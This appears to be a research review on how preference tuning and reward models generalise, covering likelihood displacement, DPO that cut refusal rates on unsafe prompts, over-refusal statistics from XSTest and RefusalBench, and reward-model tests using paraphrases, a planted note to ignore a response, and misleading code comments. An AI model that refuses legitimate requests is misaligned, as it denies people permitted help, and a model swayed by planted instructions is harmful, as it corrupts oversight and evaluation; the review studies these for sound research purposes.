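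Even 3^100, or about e^110, is far too low for some pairs in HH-RLHF. In one pair printed by Chen and colleagues, a user says they will check a VPN service on Trustpilot. The preferred reply is about 150 words of advice on choosing a VPN, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Pythia's reference odds against the preferred reply are e^457.6. After training, the average loss on this pair was 3.05, which corresponds to a margin of about −3. Training therefore raised the odds against the preferred reply, and the pair counts as an error even under Im and Li's more lenient criterion. Two more of the hard pairs ended with losses above 0.69. The label on the VPN pair is debatable, since "You're welcome" is a natural reply to someone who has finished asking questions. Chen and colleagues observe that the easy pairs tend to have clearer labels.

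This pair also shows a problem with ranking accuracy. Suppose a tuned model gives long, helpful answers 99.9 per cent of the time and says "You're welcome" once in a thousand conversations. The probability of any particular 150-word answer is still much lower than one in a thousand, so the pair counts as wrongly ranked even though users almost always get the kind of answer raters preferred.

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with response quality during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge the model's responses to 500 training prompts against those of the reference model. The win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and test loss kept falling. They suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. A developer who trained until the rankings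 were right might therefore end up with a worse model. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from stronger reference models and collecting new comparisons on the current policy's own responses.

Besides length, uneven numbers of comparisons between responses can also cause wrong rankings. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With fifty comparisons between the two worse responses and five for each of the other pairs, it gives the best response only 0.21, the lowest of the three. The policy is too simple to fit every comparison, so it fits the most frequent kind. AuxDPO, the paper's proposed remedy, keeps the right order in this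 example.

The failure to flip rankings is an in-distribution failure because it occurs on the training pairs, but for long responses, ranking accuracy makes it look more important than it is. The failure also gives little evidence about whether a learned preference would hold under a change of distribution.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

Training may move a pair in the right direction but still leave it wrongly ranked. It can also make the preferred response less likely even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

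Earlier work had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, many training examples or long responses. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. They used persona statements also used in Im and Li's experiments. After a round of training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO separately on each of ten random prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token at the start and after its largest fall.

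| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |

The last row is benign because the variants differ only in capitalization or a leading space. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar answers made an answer with a different meaning more likely.

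This result would be impossible under Im and Li's assumptions. If only the last layer changes, an update on a single pair raises the score of No, lowers that of Never and doesn't change any other token's score, so No must become more likely. But full fine-tuning also moves the prompt's embedding in the direction of No's last-layer vector minus Never's, which raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way.

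A simplified case shows how the probability of Yes can rise. Suppose the three tokens lie on a line, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. The step from Never to No points towards Yes. If the embedding moves two units in that direction, the score of Yes rises by 2, that of No falls by 2 and that of Never falls by 4. Starting probabilities of 0.85 for No, 0.10 for Yes and 0.05 for Never become 0.13, 0.86 and 0.001. The odds of No against Never rise from 17 to about 126, so the reward margin is positive and the pair counts as learned, even though the model now usually outputs Yes.

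For longer responses, the embeddings inside the responses matter as well. Razin and colleagues add up the embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, giving a vector S⁺, and do the same for the rejected response, giving S⁻. Their measure of similarity, the CHES score, is

S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

A high CHES score predicts displacement. To check this, the researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. Preferred responses became less probable in the high-scoring groups, with larger drops at higher scores, and more probable in the low-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other had been suggested earlier as a predictor, but it did not predict displacement. The CHES score partly reflects length. Nearly all the embeddings have positive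 inner products with one another, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score.

Im and Li derive a similar explanation from their own equations. When the same response is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another in the same cluster, the two copies receive almost the same updates, so their likelihoods rise or fall together. The likelihoods of heavily overlapping responses can become linked in this way across many pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives direct evidence of such links. After one gradient step on a single pair, lightly edited versions of the preferred response also became more likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed.

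In its most worrying result, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that using DPO to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself and marked refusals as better than answers. If both responses were of the same type, a separate reward model picked the better one. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70 per cent of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

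This is the clearest in-distribution failure in the literature on DPO. The prompts are the training prompts, the responses came from the model being tuned, and the result is a count of what the model wrote, so neither a shift in prompts nor a quirk of probabilities can explain it. The data is partly at fault, because a pair of two refusals teaches the model which wording is better but never compares refusing with complying. Probability then moves to compliant answers outside the pair, much as in Xu and colleagues' example of a response that no one compared. But more pairs from the same source would not have helped, and a guarantee of positive margins would not have ruled out the failure.

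When Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Training on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels, avoided the problem altogether.

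The experiment used small models and a deliberately narrow task. Razin and colleagues note that direct preference methods have often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in much ordinary training. Still, it has been well replicated. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on displacement and looks for penalties that would prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response, based on the current probabilities of both responses in the pair. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for direct methods. It suggests that pairs of similar responses can be informative even when a margin-based loss is the wrong way to learn from them.

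### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Training to refuse can also spread too far. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden or where to buy a can of coke. They added 200 unsafe questions as contrasts, many of which differ from a safe one by only a few words, so that a model could not do well by answering everything. They then read and labelled the responses by hand. These are the results for the safe questions:

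| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

GPT-4 also refused all but one of the unsafe questions, which shows that a model can avoid most false refusals without becoming permissive. Over half of the safe questions it refused were about private details of fictional characters.

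Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models react too strongly to certain words. The margin equation gives a reason to expect this. After training on prompts about killing people, a modest component along the learned direction is enough to move a question about killing a Python process towards refusal. But a model can also refuse a question it has read correctly. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 evidently registered the harmless context, since it replied that it could not help with harming anyone, in a video game or in real life.

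Over-refusal looks like the effect of a small shift, since the refused requests are worded much like harmful ones but call for a different response. XSTest can't confirm this, because it tests finished chat models and does not measure how far its questions are from their training data. Preference fine-tuning is also not the only cause. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals by more than half without changing the model's weights. *When Safety Becomes an Outlier* (2026) also reports false refusals in a model fine-tuned on a fixed refusal, without preference pairs. The model refused 9.2 per cent of XSTest's safe questions and 76.0 per cent of the unsafe ones.

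Newer models still have this problem. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same prompts about biological research, sorted by risk. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, among others, to 94.9 per cent for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts designed as legitimate requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused 57.9 per cent of these but 51.9 per cent of the borderline prompts. A developer may deliberately choose a high refusal rate in biology, preferring to turn away some honest researchers rather than help one dangerous user. Refusing legitimate prompts more often than borderline ones is harder to explain this way and looks like a failure to tell them apart.

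Some differences between models reflect how cautious they are in general. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.84 between how often models refused harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones near the boundary. A false refusal rate alone therefore can't show whether a model has a low threshold for refusing or can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. XSTest's paired contrasts help separate these explanations, but its results may not carry over to other tests. In *SSP-Bench*, XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with scores on newly generated boundary questions.

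The opposite error also occurs: a model that refuses a harmful request may comply once someone has reworded it.

### Reward models and changes of wording

Explicit reward models are sensitive to wording too. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* by altering pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested ten of the highest-scoring models available in December 2024. Seven gave each response a score, and three were language models that chose between two responses. For three of the ten models, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after some of the changes.

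| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2-Reward 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 to 91 | 89 to 89 | 93 to 92 |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91 to 75 | 88 to 80 | 92 to 82 |
| Preferred response quoted before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 91 to 82 | 92 to 83 | 95 to 81 |
| Answer formats swapped in maths problems | 95 to 73 | 94 to 95 | 97 to 83 |

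Some changes lowered accuracy much more. When Wu and colleagues labelled each line of the better program with the comment "bad" and each line of the worse one with "good", one model's accuracy fell from 96 to 10 per cent. That change was meant to mislead, so the paraphrases are better evidence about ordinary use.

A paraphrase might make the better response worse, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee equivalence. This is unlikely to account for most of the drop. For accuracy to fall from 91 to 75 per cent for this reason alone, the correct order would have to change in about a fifth of the paraphrased pairs. Wu and colleagues also checked a small sample by hand and found the altered texts reasonable. The drop is therefore mostly a failure under a small shift that changes the wording but not the preferences.

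Swapping the formats also revealed a flaw in the original test. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well by favouring boxes. After the swap, the correct solutions received lower scores and the incorrect ones higher scores, which suggests that several models had relied on this shortcut. The box is a spurious feature of the kind that Teney and colleagues describe, and the original scores overstated how well those models judged mathematics. InternLM2-Reward's accuracy did not fall, so the shortcut is avoidable. Rankings between models were also fragile, as the scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

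As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. They compared it with a standard model on the hard chat questions in RewardBench:

| | Standard | Trained for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 70.6% | 66.4% |
| Accuracy on the altered pairs | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Drop under paraphrase | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
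| Drop under the other changes | 17.1 points | 8.9 points |

Training on paraphrases halved the drop in accuracy under changes not seen in training, though it hardly helped with paraphrases here. But it lowered accuracy on altered safety questions from 75.3 to 73.1 per cent. On the hard chat questions, a developer who looked only at accuracy on the original pairs would have picked the standard model, which did worse once the wording changed. Wu and colleagues also used the standard model and the one trained on paraphrases to choose the best of 64 responses to a prompt, or to select training examples for a policy. Another language model preferred the results of the model trained on paraphrases in up to 59 per cent of cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same benchmark to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

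## Experiments that move the tuned model to a new domain or language

Some experiments train a model on one kind of material and test it on another, such as training on Reddit posts and testing on news articles, or training on English and testing on Korean. This is a larger shift than rewording a request, which keeps the subject the same. Until 2023, most studies of RLHF tested models on the kind of input they were trained on. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared training methods on in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and two studies from 2026 build on its design.

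### Supervised tuning, best-of-16 and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared three ways of tuning LLaMA 7B, a model from early 2023. Supervised tuning trains the model on written demonstrations. Best-of-16 samples sixteen responses from the supervised model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. RLHF trains the supervised model further with PPO. For summarization, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For instruction following, the unfamiliar inputs came from AlpacaEval, which collects requests from public datasets, and from a new set of instructions with several steps that build on each other. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

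Best-of-16 beat RLHF, and RLHF beat supervised tuning, at summarizing both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. At following instructions, RLHF did best on every test set. Performance dropped by about the same amount for all three methods on AlpacaEval, but on the multi-step instructions it dropped much less for RLHF than for supervised tuning. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be why RLHF models do well with real users, whose requests often differ a great deal from the training data.

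Performance dropped equally on news for best-of-16 and supervised tuning because the reward model was nearly as accurate on news as on Reddit. It agreed with raters on 75.8 per cent of Reddit pairs and 71.6 per cent of news pairs, and human raters also agree with one another slightly less often on news. Since the reward model could still pick a good summary, the loss came from the supervised model that wrote the sixteen candidates.

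RLHF also made the outputs less varied, mostly among summaries of the same post. For the largest model in the older OPT family, summaries of a single post had a semantic diversity of 0.06 after RLHF and 0.45 after supervised tuning. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the summaries, so 0 means they all have the same meaning. Summaries of different posts were equally varied under both methods, at 0.73, though in LLaMA 7B they were slightly less varied after RLHF.

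Kirk and colleagues tried penalties from 0.01 to 1.0 for moving away from the reference model and found that stronger ones reduced variety further and generally lowered quality. A stronger penalty should have restored variety, because the reference is the supervised model, whose outputs vary. The loss of variety therefore probably comes from the way PPO training proceeds, not from the objective. It may also be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a variant of RLHF that, in all three models tested, gave more varied answers than plain RLHF and scored higher on MT-Bench, a general test outside the training data, with GPT-4 as the judge.

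RLHF's lead over supervised tuning depends on the demonstrations, too. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks once the training prompts varied, and traced much of its reputation for memorizing to the use of one fixed prompt. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simple model with K possible solution methods, supervised tuning succeeds on new problems if each method they require makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers. That is about 14 per cent when K is 1,000. The decision-making tasks involve no preference pairs, so the results don't overturn Kirk and colleagues' ranking, but they make it less likely to reflect a fixed difference between the two methods.

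### Five preference methods and three changes of domain

Karouzos and colleagues extended the comparison to five ways of learning from preferences. PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are online methods, which sample new responses during training and score them with a reward model. GRPO compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. DPO, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. KTO needs only single responses marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO uses no reference model and adds its preference term to ordinary supervised training. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining corpus, which helps rule out the possibility that test data leaked into pretraining.

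Each experiment has a source domain with preference labels and a target domain without them:

| Task | Source | Target | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles | GPT-5-nano |
| Helpful answers | AskEngineers | AskCulinary | GPT-5-nano |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm | OpenAI's moderation model |

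In the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano picks the better of two responses, one from the model and one written by a human, shown in random order. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. The safety task changes only the kind of harm. The standard stays the same because both kinds of request call for a safe response. A moderation model can detect harmful text, but a model that refused every request would also pass this check.

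The generalization gap is the source win rate minus the target win rate. Karouzos and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of good transfer. They conclude that offline methods perform best on the source domain but fail to transfer, most likely because they overfit to cues specific to it.

### What a gap of 32 points measures

The summarization results for Llama-3.1-8B look at first like strong support for that conclusion:

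| Training | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| Supervised, on Reddit | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Supervised, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| Supervised, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

DPO's gap is more than eight times GRPO's, but the two score within 0.7 points of each other on news. Nearly all of the difference comes from Reddit, where DPO scores 27 points higher. Compared with the supervised model they started from, DPO gained 22.0 points on news, GRPO 22.7 and PPO 23.6. On Reddit, DPO gained 30.3 points and GRPO gained 3.0. PPO's gap looks the best of the three because it lost 15.3 points on Reddit, the task it trained on.

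DPO did not over-specialize here, if that means improving on the training domain while getting worse on others. It gained 44.9 points on Reddit and 42.1 on news. Most of the gap between the two domains existed before tuning, when it was already 29 points.

The results support a weaker version of the claim, that DPO's Reddit score is a poor guide to its news score. A developer who chose DPO for its 27-point lead on Reddit would have gained nothing on news, whereas in Miller and colleagues' image experiments, a lead of that size on the original distribution usually brought a lead on others. KTO also fits the description better than DPO. Its win rate was 79.00 per cent on Reddit and 41.00 per cent on news, a gain over the supervised model of 19 points on Reddit but only 5 on news. ORPO, at 60.96 and 35.30 per cent, scored close to the supervised model in both domains, so its 25.66-point gap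 is similar to the one the supervised model already had.

Choosing the model with the smaller gap can even mean choosing one that is worse in both domains. Karouzos and colleagues also changed the supervised stage before running DPO on the Reddit preferences. With supervised training on news alone, DPO had a win rate of 67.83 per cent on Reddit and 56.82 on news, a gap of 11.0 points. With supervised training on a mixture of Reddit and news, the win rates were 87.72 and 68.50, a gap of 19.2. The mixture was better by about 20 points on Reddit and 12 on news, despite the larger gap.

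Part of the problem is that the two win rates are not directly comparable. Each measures the model against the human summaries of its own domain, and the news summaries may be harder to beat. A model in the study with supervised training on news alone won 54.90 per cent of comparisons on news and 66.20 per cent on Reddit. It did better on the domain it had not trained on, so Reddit is probably the easier test.

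That run also gives a better estimate of the loss caused by the shift, measured as how far a model falls short of one trained on the target domain. Among the supervised models, the Reddit-trained one scored 18.8 points lower than the news-trained one on news, but the news-trained one scored 6.6 points higher than the Reddit-trained one on Reddit. A study that tested only one direction could report either result as the effect of a change of domain. Karouzos and colleagues have no run with human preference pairs on news articles, so the same comparison isn't possible for DPO or GRPO.

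The order of the methods reverses on OLMo-3-7B, where DPO had a gap of −0.96 and GRPO a gap of 8.30, although their news scores were again almost equal, at 41.70 and 42.80. DPO's small gap is not evidence of better generalization, because the run barely changed the model. Its Reddit score was 40.74, slightly below the untuned model's 41.78. When the supervised stage used the mixture, DPO reached 87.78 on Reddit and 66.90 on news. This jump suggests that the results depend heavily on whether a particular run improves the model at all, and the win rates are reported without any spread across random seeds.

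On the question-answering task, the gaps are close to zero for most methods, which Karouzos and colleagues take as evidence that helpfulness transfers well between domains. However, Llama-3.1-8B had little improvement to transfer. The untuned model already won 61.37 per cent of comparisons on AskCulinary. After tuning on AskEngineers, it won 61.45 per cent with DPO, 62.00 with GRPO and 58.05 with PPO. Tuning on preferences about engineering answers did little to improve cooking answers. The near-zero gap doesn't reveal this, because a model can have such a gap whether it carries over everything it learned or learned very little.

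### Safety training on new sets of harmful requests

If offline training were the cause of poor transfer, DPO should also do badly when harmful requests change. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, tested this with LLaMA 7B. They took the supervised AlpacaFarm model, which had no dedicated safety training, and tuned it on a combination of ordinary instructions and safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. Then they counted how often each model complied with harmful requests from that dataset and from two others. These are the rates at a low sampling temperature:

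| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (training source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

DPO and PPO transferred far better than KTO and ORPO, so whether a method is online or offline explains little here. The first row shows how much harder the new datasets are for a model without safety preferences, so the DPO and PPO results are more impressive than their raw rates suggest. PPO complied less often on DataAdvisor than on the source of its training data.

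Best-of-16 used the same reward model as PPO but improved little on the supervised model. It can only pick from the sixteen sampled responses, and if nearly all of them comply with the request, there may be no refusal to pick. This limit mattered much less on summarization, where every candidate was at least an attempt at a summary.

Janiak and colleagues also found that DPO and KTO kept their factual accuracy on new instructions at least as well as PPO. On AlpacaEval, accuracy fell by 12.5 points for KTO, 14.6 for DPO and 17.3 for PPO. On the multi-step instructions, where Kirk and colleagues had found a large advantage for RLHF over supervised tuning, the supervised model's factual accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Janiak and colleagues suspect that overall win rates partly reward style or brevity, so RLHF's advantage there may not have come from accuracy. They tested each method at only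 one setting, and the strength of the penalty differed between methods, so small differences between their results mean little.

### Labels from a larger model

A developer who has prompts from the target domain but no preference labels can use another model to supply the labels, a method called pseudo-labelling. In Karouzos and colleagues' version, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes up to three responses to each target prompt. Each becomes the preferred response in a pair and the original human response becomes the rejected one, without any comparison of the two before training. In a check on 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred Llama's response 96.5 per cent of the time for news and 97.5 per cent for cooking.

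Synthetic pairs produced the largest gains in the study. For Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on synthetic news pairs reached a win rate of 78.50 per cent on news, 20 points higher than DPO on real Reddit preferences. On AskCulinary, where real preferences from AskEngineers had added almost nothing, synthetic pairs raised DPO's win rate to 75.52 per cent. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked about as well as all of it, with DPO dropping by 1.4 points and KTO gaining 1.4.

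Much of this comes from imitating a larger model rather than from preference learning. Supervised training on the 70B model's summaries, without any rejected responses, gave a win rate of 83.37 per cent on news, higher than DPO on the full pairs. These models also did very well on Reddit, which was absent from their synthetic training data. The supervised one won 95.70 per cent there, more than DPO did after training on Reddit preferences. The models evidently learned a general way of writing summaries that the judge prefers, and the change of domain hardly hindered it.

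The evaluation's design also favours these models. In the training pairs, the larger model's response is labelled as better than the human one, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers the tuned model's response to a human one. Training on the target labels therefore teaches the same distinction that the test measures. A win rate of 83 per cent is good evidence that the tuned model can imitate the larger one on news articles, but weaker evidence that its summaries serve readers better.

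Synthetic data also reduced variety. The table gives the semantic diversity of sixteen summaries of the same news article, on the scale that Kirk and colleagues used:

| Training data | Supervised | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic news data | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With synthetic data, supervised training alone lowers variety to 0.07, so the preference objective didn't cause this drop. Karouzos and colleagues say online training preserves variety because the model explores while it trains. The lower row fits that explanation, but in the upper row PPO, an online method, has the least variety of all, and KTO, an offline method, is second only to supervised tuning.

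Sixteen similar summaries of one article aren't necessarily a defect, since a reader wants only one, and Karouzos and colleagues note that consistency may mean fewer invented facts. But summaries of unrelated articles also became alike, which is more troubling. The synthetic-data DPO model used the same template to summarize articles about food trends, holidays on Greek islands and the rules of football, giving first what the article discusses, then what the author argues or advises, and then what else the article recommends. The judge evaluates one summary at a time beside its reference, so it cannot penalize a template that recurs across articles.

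### What the judges miss

Language models judged most of these comparisons, and they can miss whether an answer suits the new domain. One AskCulinary user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The Llama model tuned with DPO on AskEngineers answered that the vegetables keep the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. Models that had been trained on cooking answers mentioned stock, gravy and mirepoix. Karouzos and colleagues found that automated judges often rate both kinds of answer as helpful, which may be one reason the gaps on the question-answering task are so small. They also wrote a judge prompt that favors ordinary kitchen vocabulary and marks down engineering jargon, but writing such a prompt requires knowing in advance what matters in the new domain.

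Human raters are also an imperfect check. Karouzos and colleagues asked volunteers to compare 60 pairs of answers in each domain. Excluding ties, each volunteer agreed with GPT-5-nano on 62 to 80 per cent of pairs, and volunteers agreed with one another on 69 per cent of the engineering pairs and 77 per cent of the cooking pairs. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another volunteer, but the volunteers were not required to know anything about engineering or cooking. Agreement also varies with the question. In Janiak and colleagues' checks, the judge matched human verdicts on 98.4 per cent of safety items but only 63.2 per cent of items about conciseness.

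A judge's errors do the most damage when they differ between domains, because the gap then measures the judge as well as the model. Kirk and colleagues had two people label a small sample of their summaries, 25 for each model and domain. The gaps in the last column follow from their win rates:

| Judge | Model | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| GPT-4 | Supervised | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
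| People | RLHF | 48% | 30% | 18 points |
| People | Supervised | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

When GPT-4 judged the summaries, the supervised model's win rate fell twice as much on news as the RLHF model's, but when human labellers judged them, it fell about half as much. With so few summaries, the reversal could easily be chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees well with people. That is fair for three of the four win rates, but GPT-4 gave the supervised model's news summaries a win rate 22 points lower than the labellers did. The sample is too small to show which method generalizes better on summarization, and a larger one would cost little compared with the training runs.

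### From English to other languages

A change of language replaces nearly all the words in both the prompt and the response, so one might expect it to be the hardest shift of all. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that at least one preference crosses it well. They ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. Then they gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. An automatic scorer, Google's Perspective API, rated the results. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

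| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained all the weights of the two smaller models but only small add-on matrices in the larger ones, with under 2 per cent of the parameters. The continuations became somewhat less fluent in every model and less varied in most, with the clearest losses of variety in Llama and Aya-23. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on multiple-choice tests in four languages hardly changed, so the tuning had not simply erased its ability in those languages.

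Im and Li's last-layer theory can't explain this result, because the theory requires shared response tokens and Korean continuations share very few with English ones. The preference must have transferred between languages in earlier layers, and Li and colleagues looked for which layers these are in mGPT.

Li and colleagues studied the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the model's internal state when active. This addition makes some output tokens more likely. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors closest to the direction the classifier learned. Thirty-six of the corresponding neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

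Several of the 36 neurons promote words for the same concept in many languages, such as sexual terms in English, Russian, Spanish and French. Toxic prompts in other languages activated them too. When Li and colleagues turned down these 36 of the model's nearly 200,000 neurons by hand, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up just four of them made the model continue harmless openings such as "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. DPO in English had lowered the activation of the 36 neurons in every language. The intervention is strong evidence that these neurons drive toxic text across languages, though it doesn't prove that DPO works only through them.

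If shared neurons carry the preference, it should transfer best to languages that the model represents much as it represents English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by checking how often mGPT's internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of its English translation. Across languages, this accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity (0.73). Toxicity fell most in Spanish, Italian, Dutch and related languages, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. But those last four also had the least pretraining data, so similarity to English may matter in itself or may only reflect how well the model knows a language. Training on Korean pairs and testing on English would help to separate these explanations, but every run in the study trained on English and tested on other languages.

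Other preferences have transferred less well between languages. Li and colleagues cite work in which preference tuning on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages, and studies in which training to refuse malicious requests transferred poorly, even to Chinese, which has plenty of pretraining data. Summarization, however, transferred well with an English reward model. One possible reason refusal transfers less well than detoxification is that detoxification only requires suppressing something the model already represents in the same way in every language, while refusal requires recognizing a harmful purpose and then giving a different kind of answer. Repeating the neuron measurements on a model trained to refuse would show whether refusal depends on neurons shared across languages.

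## Experiments on reward models given unfamiliar preference data

Reward models are easier than policies to test on new material because they only have to pick the better response in an already labelled pair, so researchers don't need a judge to rate generated text. Developers often choose training settings for reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset, as Lin and colleagues did when they compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models. How well that accuracy predicts performance on unfamiliar pairs depends a good deal on what researchers are comparing.

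### Reward models that favour a persona

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest early test in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one dataset for training and another for testing, and fine-tuned reward models from the LLaMA family. In six of their eight categories of shift, the two datasets simply differ a lot. For example, after training on Python problems, LLaMA-30B picked the better answer to 84 per cent of US history questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75 per cent on much harder ones.

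The other two categories test for particular mistakes. In a simplified version of one test, the user asks for an animal that barks, says not to answer in capitals, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer, and they also tended to prefer answers that repeat common misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour a persona common in internet text rather than to check whether a response follows the instruction.

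A comparison with an untrained rule supports this. The rule picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. LLaMA-30B's choices matched the rule's on 70 per cent of the test pairs and the correct answer on only 66 per cent. Shifts that were hard for the rule were usually hard for the trained model too, with a correlation of 0.7. Models trained directly on the test domains did almost perfectly on most of them, so lack of ability doesn't explain this difficulty. The trained models may have picked up predictability as a shortcut, but the rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how much their mistakes overlapped with the rule's.

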